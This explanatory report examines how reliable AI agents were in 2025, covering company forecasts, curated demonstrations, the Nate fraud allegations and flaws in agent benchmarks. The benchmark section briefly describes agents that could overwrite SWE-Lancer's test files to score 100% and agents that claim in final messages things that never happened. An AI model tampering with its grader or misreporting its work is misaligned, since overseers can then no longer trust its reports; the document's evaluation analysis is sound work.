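# How reliably AI agents worked in 2025: reported successes, their caveats and the skeptics' case

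## What was promised of AI agents in 2025, and what reliability means

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a database or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent acts on an instruction, receives the result and acts again until it finishes the job or gets stuck. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defined agents more loosely as systems that "can do work for you independently" (quoted by Simon Willison in *Introducing Operator*, 2025).

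In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies released agents to the public, and several technology executives said that such systems would soon do the work of employees. People argued all year about whether the agents worked, and the argument was hard to settle partly because "works" can mean that an agent managed a task once or that it manages the task every time. Agents have improved greatly since then, so figures from 2025 describe only that year's systems.

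### One errand, step by step

On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a companion page about the model inside Operator, lists a handful of errands the company had tried on it. In one, the user asks whether the American retailer Target has a deal on Poppi, a brand of prebiotic soda. If so, the user wants the watermelon flavor in the 12-ounce can, with the deal applied, and wants to know whether the drink is gluten free.

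That request is the instruction. Software around the model takes a screenshot of the browser and passes it to the model with the request. The model writes out its reasoning about what to do next, then outputs an action, such as a click on the search box. The software performs the click with a virtual mouse and takes a new screenshot, which is the model's next observation. The search box is now active, so the model's next action is to type the brand name, and it then observes a page of results. The loop continues through the product page, the flavor, the can size, the deal and the list of ingredients. It ends when the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user, such as a password. (OpenAI describes this loop, but the specific clicks here are illustrative.) Within the loop, the only check on progress is the model's own reading of the screenshots. If it mistakes a twelve-pack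 for a single can, it keeps shopping for the wrong item unless a later screenshot leads it to correct the mistake.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For the soda errand, it includes the remote browser, the screenshots, the virtual mouse and keyboard, and a second model that monitors the screen and can pause the work if something suspicious appears. An agent's results always depend on both the model and the scaffold. On a test of general computer use, for example, OpenAI found that the same model did better with a higher limit on steps, which is a scaffold setting.

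A run is one attempt at the errand, from instruction to final result. OpenAI made ten runs of the soda errand and counted nine as successes, a success rate of 90%, but did not publish the rule it used to count them. The grader, which may be a test program, another model or a person, decides whether a run succeeded. In this errand, the grader had to decide whether "Get me the type of deal that comes with this" meant putting the soda in the basket or just reporting the offer. A strict grader would also fail a run that found the right can but got the gluten question wrong, while a lenient one might pass it.

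Ten runs are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If an agent succeeds in nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 56% to above 99%.

### Why nine times in ten can be good or useless

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all. One honestly graded success is enough to establish it, and Operator's model clearly had it on the soda errand. Reliability also requires the agent to succeed every time, keep succeeding under small changes, warn when it may fail, and do no serious damage when it fails.

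If the 90% figure is accurate, an agent is a useful assistant as long as checking its work takes the user less time than doing the errand. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) states that the agent should request approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. A user who finds orange soda in the basket can then decline the order, and loses a minute.

Now suppose an office manager lets the same agent place a thousand orders a month and nobody checks them. About a hundred will be wrong, and someone would have to go through all thousand to find them, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The success rate is the same in both cases, but here nobody catches the errors. Some errors are hard to catch even for a user who checks. If the agent misreads a label about gluten but still puts the right soda in the basket, the user can't see the mistake by looking at the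 basket.

OpenAI's launch material contains evidence on the other parts of reliability. The company asked the model to find a London concert hall for 150 people on a venue-hire site, within a price limit and with parking and wheelchair access. When the prompt spelled out the hours and suggested looking in the site's filter section, eight of ten runs succeeded. With a vaguer prompt, three of ten did. If the wording made no difference, a gap that wide would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. But OpenAI itself concluded that reliability "might change depending on how we are prompting the task", which would mean that the agent is less reliable for users who don't know which hints help.

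On warning, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the launch page for an agent that searches the web and writes reports, concedes that the system often fails to convey its uncertainty accurately. This is a serious flaw in a research tool, because a reader who cannot tell which claims are uncertain has to check them all. To limit damage, OpenAI mainly narrowed what its Operator agent would do. It trained the model to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and required the user to watch it work on email and financial sites. These sensible precautions also suggest how far OpenAI trusted the agent to work alone. Later in the year, researchers measured several of these properties by running agents repeatedly on the same task.

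### The forecasts for 2025

The most quoted forecast comes from Altman (2025), who wrote in an early January blog post, "Reflections", that the year might bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) reports that he called 2025 the year that "agents will work". He was more careful on his blog in February. He imagined a future software-engineering agent as a fairly junior colleague that could handle tasks of up to a couple of days but would need a lot of supervision and be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He also expected people to spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. By June he was stating outright that the year had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work".

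Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Financial Times in January that 2025 would be the year when AI could do the work of "a PhD student or an early degree professional" in a field. Marcus (2025) later quoted this alongside Altman's statement in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, as a promise to hold the industry to. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Amodei also described "virtual collaborators" that would write and test code, talk to coworkers and draft design documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among those who had said that mid-level programmers would soon be unnecessary, perhaps within the year.

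Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, took the opposite view on January 1. In a list of 25 predictions for the year, he wrote under "High confidence" that agents would be "endlessly hyped" and "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. The list is in his essay in *Review of past predictions*.

These forecasts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amodei's is about capability, and an AI that did a doctoral student's work some of the time would arguably fulfill it. Altman's is about economic effect, and the words "may" and "first" make it hard to refute, since a few companies with visibly changed output would be enough. Marcus's is about reliability, but he gave no success rate below which an agent counts as "far from reliable", and he made an exception for narrow uses. All three could have come true in a year when agents did impressive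 things, changed some companies and still needed supervision. Much then depends on whether programming counts as a narrow use, since it is a single occupation but also a very large industry, and the one the agents' makers know best.

### What the companies released

- **January 23:** OpenAI released Operator as a research preview for American subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.
- **February 2:** OpenAI released deep research, which spends 5 to 30 minutes reading online sources and then writes a report, "at the level of a research analyst" in OpenAI's description.
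- **February 24:** Anthropic announced Claude Code, its agent for programmers, together with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as recorded that day by Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*.
- **About March 6:** A Chinese startup launched a preview of Manus, a general agent for jobs such as screening résumés, planning trips and analyzing stocks. Fortune (2025) reported the company's claim that it beat OpenAI's deep research on some fronts, and China Daily quoted its chief scientist calling it "truly autonomous".
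- **May 16:** OpenAI released a research preview of Codex, a software-engineering agent that runs in the cloud and works on many tasks in parallel, as OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes.
- **July 17:** OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, which also took over deep research's ability to search and read at length.
- **November and December:** Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the year's agents stronger models to run on.

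The promises sometimes didn't match the products. Less than three weeks after Altman wrote of agents joining the workforce, OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had trouble with two basic office tasks, creating slideshows and managing calendars. OpenAI called Operator a "research preview", which is a fair label for such a system. Anyone who judges the year by what the companies claimed will reach very different conclusions depending on whether they use the chief executives' forecasts or the limitations listed on the launch pages.

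### Two verdicts

Marcus returned to his forecast around the start of August. He granted that all the big companies had introduced agents, but said that none, to his knowledge, was reliable outside very narrow uses. He blamed language models themselves, which in his view imitate text without understanding it, and added that tasks with many steps offer many chances for error. He still expected agents eventually to be among the biggest time-savers ever. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable" and judged sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions correct.

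His evidence in August included a university benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring), whose results can be examined. Agents failed some of its tasks about 70% of the time. Much of the rest was news stories, a complaint on Reddit and a social-media post from an AI enthusiast who could find no use for ChatGPT agent. Disappointed users are more likely to post than satisfied ones, so complaints overrepresent failures, much as company demonstrations overrepresent successes. ChatGPT agent, the newest product he discussed, was also only a few weeks old.

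At the end of 2025, a year after Altman's post, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport went through the predictions and wrote in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that "none of that ended up happening". He cited Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had complained of "overpredictions" in the industry and preferred to speak of a decade of the agent. In early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had been roughly what he expected, with models "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and going beyond that in code. This was a weaker claim than he had made a year before, but still far more positive than Newport's assessment.

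Newport makes an exception for code. He complains that no equivalent of Claude Code or Codex appeared for other kinds of work. But he treats the skill of these two agents as already established "in previous years" and as a reason for the optimism at the start of 2025. Claude Code dates from February 2025 and the Codex agent from May. Coding agents are therefore part of the year's record, probably the largest part, and a negative verdict on 2025 that sets them aside omits the best evidence against it.

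His most vivid example of failure is a run in which ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. One run can't show how often such failures happened, but OpenAI's own figures from January make this one easier to believe. When OpenAI had Operator's model search the property site Redfin for a townhouse in Seattle, the company counted three successes in ten attempts.

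## How demonstrations were staged, curated or left under-specified

OpenAI reported that Operator succeeded in three of ten attempts at a townhouse search on Redfin. At that rate, recording a flawless run would take three or four tries on average, and OpenAI could have published only that run as a promotional film, without the count.

In a demonstration, someone, usually the agent's maker, chooses and presents an example of the agent at work. In a staged demonstration, people secretly do work that viewers credit to the software. A curated one shows genuine runs that the maker selected for their results. An under-specified one reports something that happened but leaves out conditions a reader would need to judge it. Only staging requires a lie, but the other two can mislead viewers just as badly about what the agent will do for them.

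### Making a demonstration

A company making a two-minute film of its agent booking a trip can choose which trip to show. The developers know from testing which requests the agent handles well, so they will probably pick a weekend in a large city over a week of connecting trains with a wheelchair user and a dog. It is reasonable to show a product at its best, but viewers should know who picked the task, what the alternatives were and whether the developers had already practiced on it, since an agent tuned for a month on one hotel site may fail on another.

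Someone then prepares the setting by logging the agent into the accounts it will need, saving a payment card and closing the cookie notices. Each step removes an obstacle that a customer's agent would meet. Viewers need to know about this preparation, because preparation can matter more than the product. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that a promotional video for the vehicle maker Nikola showed a prototype that appeared to be driving down a road but was rolling down a slope, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nikola paid $125 million to settle that and related allegations, without admitting or denying them.

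If the first recorded run of a demonstration fails, the team may record another, so viewers need to know how many runs there were and what counted as a success. The count should include rehearsals. A team that rewrites its instruction to the agent after each of twenty failures and then films a success has made twenty-one attempts, even if it sincerely considers the film the first take.

People can help an agent before, during and after a run. Before it, they can put hints in the prompt. OpenAI's concert-hall search went from three successes in ten to eight when the company added hints. During the run, people can answer a question, approve a payment or restart the agent when it hangs. Afterward, they can tidy up the result. People use "autonomous" both for agents that need no help and for agents that need only a little, so viewers need a list of the interventions to know what help an agent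 had.

Cutting page-loading time from a demo video is harmless if the video gives the real elapsed time. But cutting the agent's mistakes hides how common they are, which users who have to watch for them need to know. Publishing the full record of the run alongside the video solves this problem.

Finally, somebody writes the description, which is all most people will see. "The agent built an app" can mean that a folder of code exists, that the app starts, or that people use it every day. In a good description, the writer states which of these is true and who checked.

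### What extra takes do to the odds

Call the agent's success rate on a task p. A single run fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, then all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of getting at least one success to show is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An agent that succeeds 15% of the time will fail ten runs in a row with probability 0.85^10, or about 20%, so the crew gets at least one clean success in ten runs about 80% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates and numbers of runs.

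| Success rate on one run | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 15% | 39% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An agent that fails nineteen times in twenty will probably succeed at least once in thirty takes, and the film of that success may look exactly like one from an agent that hardly ever fails.

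Researchers call this pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. A tester who has made n runs and counted c successes can estimate it by calculating the share of all possible batches of k runs from the n that contain a success. That share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the Redfin search, n is 10 and c is 3, so the estimated chance of at least one success is 30% with one run, 71% with three and 92% with five.

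Reporting pass@k is honest when a good run is easy to identify. If a programmer has a thorough set of tests, an agent can write ten versions of a function and the computer can keep one that passes. For a travel plan or a stock analysis, a person would have to read all ten versions to find a good one, so pass@k doesn't reflect what a customer would experience.

The formula can also overstate how much extra takes help, because runs at the same task are often not independent. An agent that can't operate a certain kind of menu will fail every take on a site that uses it. If half of all tasks are impossible for an agent and it succeeds 30% of the time on the rest, its average success rate is 15%, as before. But on a task drawn at random, ten takes yield at least one success only 49% of the time, instead of 80%. If the maker also avoids the impossible tasks, that rises to 97%, compared with 30%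 for a single take at one of the remaining tasks.

Critics can also report runs selectively. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, and a user who posts only a failed run is being as selective as a developer who films ten runs and releases only the best.

### Nate: people behind the software

In April 2025, less than three months after OpenAI released Operator, US authorities charged Albert Saniger, the founder of an older shopping app called Nate, with fraud. Nate was supposed to do much the same job as Operator. A user who found a pair of sneakers on any retail site would tap "buy", and Nate's AI would choose the size, fill in the address and payment details and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that the app could transact "without human intervention".

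The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) recounts that an employee of one of those investors, a venture capital fund, asked about Nate's failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied in February 2020 that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. His figure excluded failed credit cards and out-of-stock items, and assumed a user base that represented the entire world. According to the SEC, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were then completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

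The fund had also tried the product. Saniger arranged for the same employee to buy something through the app, and the employee came away believing that the software had made the purchase. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. Trying a product yourself, though normally better than watching a film of it, gives little protection when the company knows who you are and controls the part you can't see. A better test would have been to place orders from accounts the company didn't recognize and time them against Saniger's claim, made to another fund, that the average order took ten seconds.

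The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to a company dashboard showing Nate's automation rate and told employees that the data was a trade secret. According to prosecutors, Nate had acquired AI from another firm and hired data scientists to develop it, but the system never completed purchases consistently. From the fall of 2021 the company also used bots, simpler programs that work only on sites they have been prepared for. Saniger had warned investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a merchant changes its site.

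These are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported that December. After a news report in June 2022 questioned Nate's use of AI, he allegedly maintained that people handled only payment risks, work related to training the AI, and purchases in certain "edge cases", according to Quinn Emanuel. The criminal and civil cases were both still at an early stage in June 2026.

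If the allegations are true, Nate's demonstrations did not show even that its software could do the task, because the software wasn't doing it. They also have no bearing on how well the agents of 2025 worked, since Nate closed in January 2023, before OpenAI or Anthropic sold anything like Operator or Claude Code. The case matters because a venture capital fund asked for a success rate, received one and tried the product, and still invested $9.4 million of the more than $40 million that Nate raised.

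### Manus: a gallery of good runs

Manus, the general agent that the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect previewed in March 2025, was a working product that did real tasks. In its launch video, co-founder Yichao Ji called it "potentially a glimpse into AGI", meaning AI with humanlike general ability (The Star, *Debut of Manus AI digital assistant from China causes stir*, 2025).

Manus (2025) displayed a gallery of finished jobs on its website. Its agent had planned an April trip to Japan and made a handbook for it, built a dashboard about Tesla's stock, prepared a physics lesson on momentum and compiled a table of startups from the latest class of Y Combinator, a startup investment program. Visitors could replay each job step by step, which was better than an edited film because they could look for wrong turns and judge how the agent reached its answer. But the company chose which jobs to show,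 and the gallery did not include the number of attempts or the share of ordinary requests that ended well.

Few people could try Manus for themselves when a reporter tested it for MIT Technology Review's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus*. Under 1% of those on the waiting list had an invitation, though the company's channel on the chat service Discord had more than 186,000 members. The reporter compared working with Manus to working with a very bright intern who sometimes misunderstands the job, makes wrong assumptions or cuts corners to finish sooner. Manus explained its reasoning clearly and improved a good deal with detailed instructions or feedback. The reporter also ran into crashes and overloaded servers, and judged the agent "promising but not perfect".

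Other early users disagreed. *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025) quotes an immunologist who praised Manus's "great quality outcomes" but found it slower than OpenAI's deep research, and a software developer who had tried hundreds of AI tools and had seen nothing like it. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it a half-finished product. Some users complained of factual mistakes, and others of crashes, which the reporters thought were probably due to a shortage of computing power. A crash is a failure for someone waiting for a report, whatever the cause. But a server shortage matters much less than factual mistakes when assessing what the agent can do, because the company can fix it by buying more servers.

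These reactions come from invited users who chose to speak up, so, like the gallery, they can't be used to work out a success rate. They do cast doubt on the company's claim that the agent works on its own. Ji called it "truly autonomous", and the company promised on its website that it got everything done "while you rest". But one early user said the agent asks questions when it needs new commands, and the MIT Technology Review reporter got much better work from it by giving it feedback.

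Some of the testimonials on Manus's own website were more candid than its slogans. A public-health professor was "ecstatic" to have the agent build an interface for tracking her organization's sustainability measures, but added that the result was "not functional at the moment", though it had given her web developer a useful mock-up. A professor at Arizona State University debugged and polished the recruitment site Manus had made for him before putting it online. A civil-rights lawyer was "blown away" by a 721-page legal research tool, but its length doesn't show that it was accurate. All three may well have saved time. They were using Manus to produce drafts, and an agent can be useful for that long before it is reliable.

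The company also announced a record score on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. It disclosed more about this test than about its gallery, and said it had tested the standard mode in the same configuration that customers used. However, it took its rivals' scores from OpenAI's launch post, so the comparison did not come from one tester running all the systems under the same conditions.

### Thirty hours of coding

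When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, it wrote that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex work. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model had built an entire application in that time with minimal oversight. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* (Field, 2025) added that the application was a chat program similar to Slack, with about 11,000 lines of code, and that the model stopped only when it had finished. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* wrote that the model "handles 30+ hours of autonomous coding", which makes what Anthropic had observed sound more like a standard capability.

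Even if this run happened as described, the claim is hard to use. "We've observed" doesn't give a success rate, which could be one in one or one in forty. If one long run in five produces a working program, a customer who wants a chat program should expect to pay for about 150 hours of running, and has to find out which of the results works. "Minimal oversight" could mean that an engineer checked on the project twice or had to rescue it twice. A chat program could be considered finished when two people can exchange messages, or only when a company could trust it with its private conversations. The second standard takes far more work, most of it invisible in a demonstration.

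The number of hours is a poor measure of achievement. A model that writes fifty tokens (word fragments) a second could type out 11,000 lines of ten tokens each in under forty minutes. It may have spent much of the remaining time usefully, testing and rewriting its code. It may also have been waiting for commands to finish, or repeating itself without making progress. An agent can work autonomously for a long time and achieve little, as when ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes on a drop-down menu. The running time also doesn't show how long the job would have taken a person. A programmer might need much more than thirty hours to write a chat program, or might adapt an existing one in an afternoon.

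If Anthropic's account is accurate, at least one agent run in 2025 stayed on course for more than a day and produced a program. That is a considerable achievement for a system of that year, since earlier agents often lost track of long jobs, repeating steps or forgetting the goal. A customer deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight would still have needed to know how many attempts were made, and to see the program and a log of human messages during the run.

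### A browser that outsiders could build

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, made a still more ambitious claim and published the code with it. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that a swarm of AI agents had run for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents...* (Goldman, 2026) put the post's views at more than 6 million. The week was the time the agents spent building the browser, though the words "build and run" in the article's full headline could be read to mean that the browser itself had run for that long.

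Cursor's Wilson Lin gives the fullest account of the method in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. He describes several designs that failed first. In one, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three. When Cursor removed the locks, the agents made small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems. In the design that worked, planner agents study the code and create tasks, worker agents each complete one task and submit the result, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week.

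Lin openly acknowledges some of the human contribution, writing that it took extensive experimentation with prompts to get the agents to cooperate. He thinks the prompts mattered more than either the model or the scaffold. The run therefore went without human intervention for a week, but only after people had spent weeks or months making such a run possible. Describing it as free of intervention is reasonable if the reader knows this. He also writes that agents "occasionally run for far too long" and that the system needs periodic fresh starts to keep them from drifting, which is another reason to distrust hours as a measure. He doesn't say whether the agents had tried and failed to build a browser before, or what the run cost. It used trillions of tokens, and at a dollar per million tokens, each trillion would cost a million dollars.

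Programmers who opened the published code soon found that the project's automated checks, which try to build and test the software after each change, were failing, and that there were no instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026) noted in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* on January 19 that these problems added to already considerable skepticism. A million lines of code would be evidence of very little if nobody could run them. The code appeared at roughly 6,000 lines an hour, too fast for anyone to read as it was produced, so the failing checks were among the few available signs of its quality.

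Cursor responded within days by adding instructions and apparently fixing the checks. Willison then built the browser on his own Mac and opened Google's home page and his own blog, which were both legible and looked mostly correct. On Google's page, the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. On his blog, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He took these glitches as evidence that the agents had not simply put a new window around an existing browser's rendering engine (the part that turns a page's code into an image), since a borrowed engine would have drawn the pages properly. This is a good argument against wholesale copying, but it can't show how much of the code the agents wrote themselves and how much came from existing libraries.

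Earlier that month, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029. He wrote that this one was more or less the quality he had had in mind, but he did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox soon.

His test is convincing because Cursor controlled so little of it. He used his own computer and picked his own pages, and any reader with the same code could repeat what he did. But he tried only two pages, which is little evidence of the browser's speed, its security against malicious sites, or its support for the thousands of features that other pages use. He also couldn't test whether a second week-long run would go as well as the first. The size of the swarm is a little uncertain too. Lin wrote of hundreds of agents running at once, while Willison (2026), after interviewing him, wrote in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that thousands of parallel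 agents built the browser. The two figures may count different things or different stages of the project.

Lin's post mentions two other jobs that attracted far less attention. In one, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own product from one programming framework to another, adding about 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the automated checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. In the other, an agent made video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the code and planned to put it into production soon. Outsiders can't check that claim as they could the browser. But this is the only one of the three jobs in which Cursor reported accepting an agent's work into a product it meant to sell, which makes it more relevant than the browser to an employer wondering what agents could do in a real company.

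## How agent benchmark scores are produced and where they mislead

Willison tested Cursor's browser on two pages he had picked himself. In a benchmark, by contrast, the agent's maker can't choose the task after seeing the result, and failures count along with successes. But a score still depends on many small decisions, and researchers who checked the popular agent benchmarks in 2025 found serious mistakes in most of them. Some of these mistakes made agents look better than they were, and others worse.

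### How a score is made

τ-bench ("tau-bench") tests customer-service agents, and its airline part has 50 tasks. In each one, a second language model plays a customer who wants, say, to move a flight to the next day. The agent chats with the customer, consults the airline's rules and uses tools to look up and change bookings in a database. A program then compares the database with an answer key, which records how it should look after a correct job. If the two match, the run is a success, though a few tasks also require certain text in the reply. The score is the agent's success rate.

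A competent agent can fail a task because the instructions are vague. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer may have to pay with "the credit card" when the account has two cards and the answer key allows only one. Asking which card to use doesn't help if the model playing the customer has no further instructions.

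The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a database, a whole computer or the live web. OSWorld, a benchmark of general computer use, includes 46 tasks in the Chrome browser. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that changes to websites had broken 13 of these tasks, often because the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed. They estimated that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. That is the largest drop that 13 broken tasks could cause, so the true figure may be lower.

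The scaffold can leak answers to the agent. One τ-bench scaffold gave the agent worked examples to imitate, and some of them came from the test itself, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They discovered this only after paying for a full set of runs. According to *TAU-bench Airline*, a page on their leaderboard's website, the results were removed on December 8, 2025.

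A tester has to decide how many runs to make and when to cut them off. Cuadron and colleagues averaged three runs because τ-bench results vary, and stopped each run after 30 turns. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, so two runs under the same model name may test different models.

A grader is only useful if the agent can't tamper with it. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance programming jobs, the agent could overwrite the test files. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without completing any of the jobs.

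Averaging then discards information about how the runs failed. Web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card number. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents through 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites. Three small agents had nearly equal success rates, between 34% and 37%. Of these, UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl but was more likely to fail at the last step after finding it, so a developer would have to fix different things in each.

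### Web agents: from nearly 90% to 61%

By early 2025, OpenAI and the developers of the open-source agent Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. These scores suggested that web browsing was almost solved. In April, *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025) argued that the tasks were too easy and the grading too lenient.

To test WebVoyager's tasks, researchers built a simple agent that could only turn a task into a Google query, open one of the links and check whether the answer was there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks. The benchmark covers just 15 websites, and its designers used a language model to generate tasks from older ones, which may be why so many need little browsing. Users who want an answer won't mind if it comes from Google, but WebVoyager is a poor measure of whether an agent can operate a website,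 because an agent can solve about half the sampled tasks without doing so.

WebVoyager's grader is also a language model. It reads the agent's closing message along with the screenshots. Agents sometimes report things in that message that didn't happen, and the grader often passed those runs. It agreed with human graders 74% to 79% of the time, depending on which model did the judging. Browser Use's reported score came from this grader.

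Xue and colleagues then assembled a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They started with an older collection of tasks written by crowd workers. Of the 650 they examined, 47% were no longer possible or had outdated solutions. They removed ambiguous tasks and sites that block automated visitors, rewrote some tasks and added new ones. At least two people graded every run from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The search-only agent completed 22% of a sample of these tasks. The full agents scored as follows.

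| Agent | Success rate, human grading |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct (early 2024) | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Xue and colleagues write that most recent agents "underperform" SeeAct, a simple agent from a year earlier. That is a little strong, because the gaps are two to eight tasks out of 300 and could easily be chance, but three newer agents did no better than SeeAct. The top two did about twice as well as SeeAct, and Anthropic's agent went from 29% to 56% between its October 2024 and February 2025 versions. The "illusion" in the paper's title therefore describes the middle of the field much better than the top.

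The low scores also depend on the test's design. Xue and colleagues made the test easier than real use by starting each agent on the right website and dropping sites with strong bot protection, but they also made it harder by telling the agents not to use Google. The mix of tasks probably mattered most. On the 83 easy tasks, which took a person five steps or fewer, Operator succeeded 83% of the time and Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90%. These figures are close to those companies had been reporting on WebVoyager, so the earlier scores may have been roughly right for easy errands. They may have misled mainly because people took them to describe browsing in general.

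Human grading is slow, so the team also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which selects the important screenshots before deciding whether a run succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judging model, WebJudge gave Operator 58.3%, only three points below the human graders' score, but agreed with them on just 83.7% of the runs. These figures imply that it passed about 20 runs that people failed and failed about 29 that people passed. With GPT-4o judging the same runs, WebJudge wrongly passed about 43 and wrongly failed about 12, which raised Operator's score to 71.8%.

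Mistakes with filters and sorting, such as a wrong price range or a missing date limit, made up 58% of Operator's errors. A user could easily miss them because they still produce a tidy page of results. Operator was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

Newer agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored far higher, at 83% and 85%, on the imitation sites that Chung and colleagues built. Those sites never change or block visitors, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones.

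### An agent that does nothing, and wrong answer keys

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues compiled complaints about agent benchmarks from different sources into a checklist based on two conditions, which they call task validity and outcome validity. Task validity requires that an agent be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader report success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how their designers reported results.

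Their best example is an agent that returns empty responses. It scores 38% on the airline part of τ-bench, ahead of the 35% they cite for an agent based on GPT-4o. The designers deliberately included 19 impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that crashes before reading the request also passes, because it leaves the database unchanged too.

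An agent can get 38 points by doing nothing, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a good agent refusing after it checks the rules. An agent with 25 successes out of 50 might have handled a broad range of requests well, or it might have done nothing on 19 tasks and completed six of the other 31.

Other graders were lenient in different ways. KernelBench tests code for graphics chips by comparing its output with that of a correct program, but the tests varied only the numbers in the input, not the input's shape or memory layout. This overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, overstated success by up to 5.2 points, partly because it accepted answers that contained the right words along with irrelevant material.

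τ-bench also has the opposite fault. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, another page on the leaderboard's website, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or specification. In one of them, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's rules allow compensation only after a change or cancellation. The answer key nevertheless includes a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the rules fails and one that breaks them passes. In another, the customer wants to use the gift card with the smallest balance first, and the key charges a different one.

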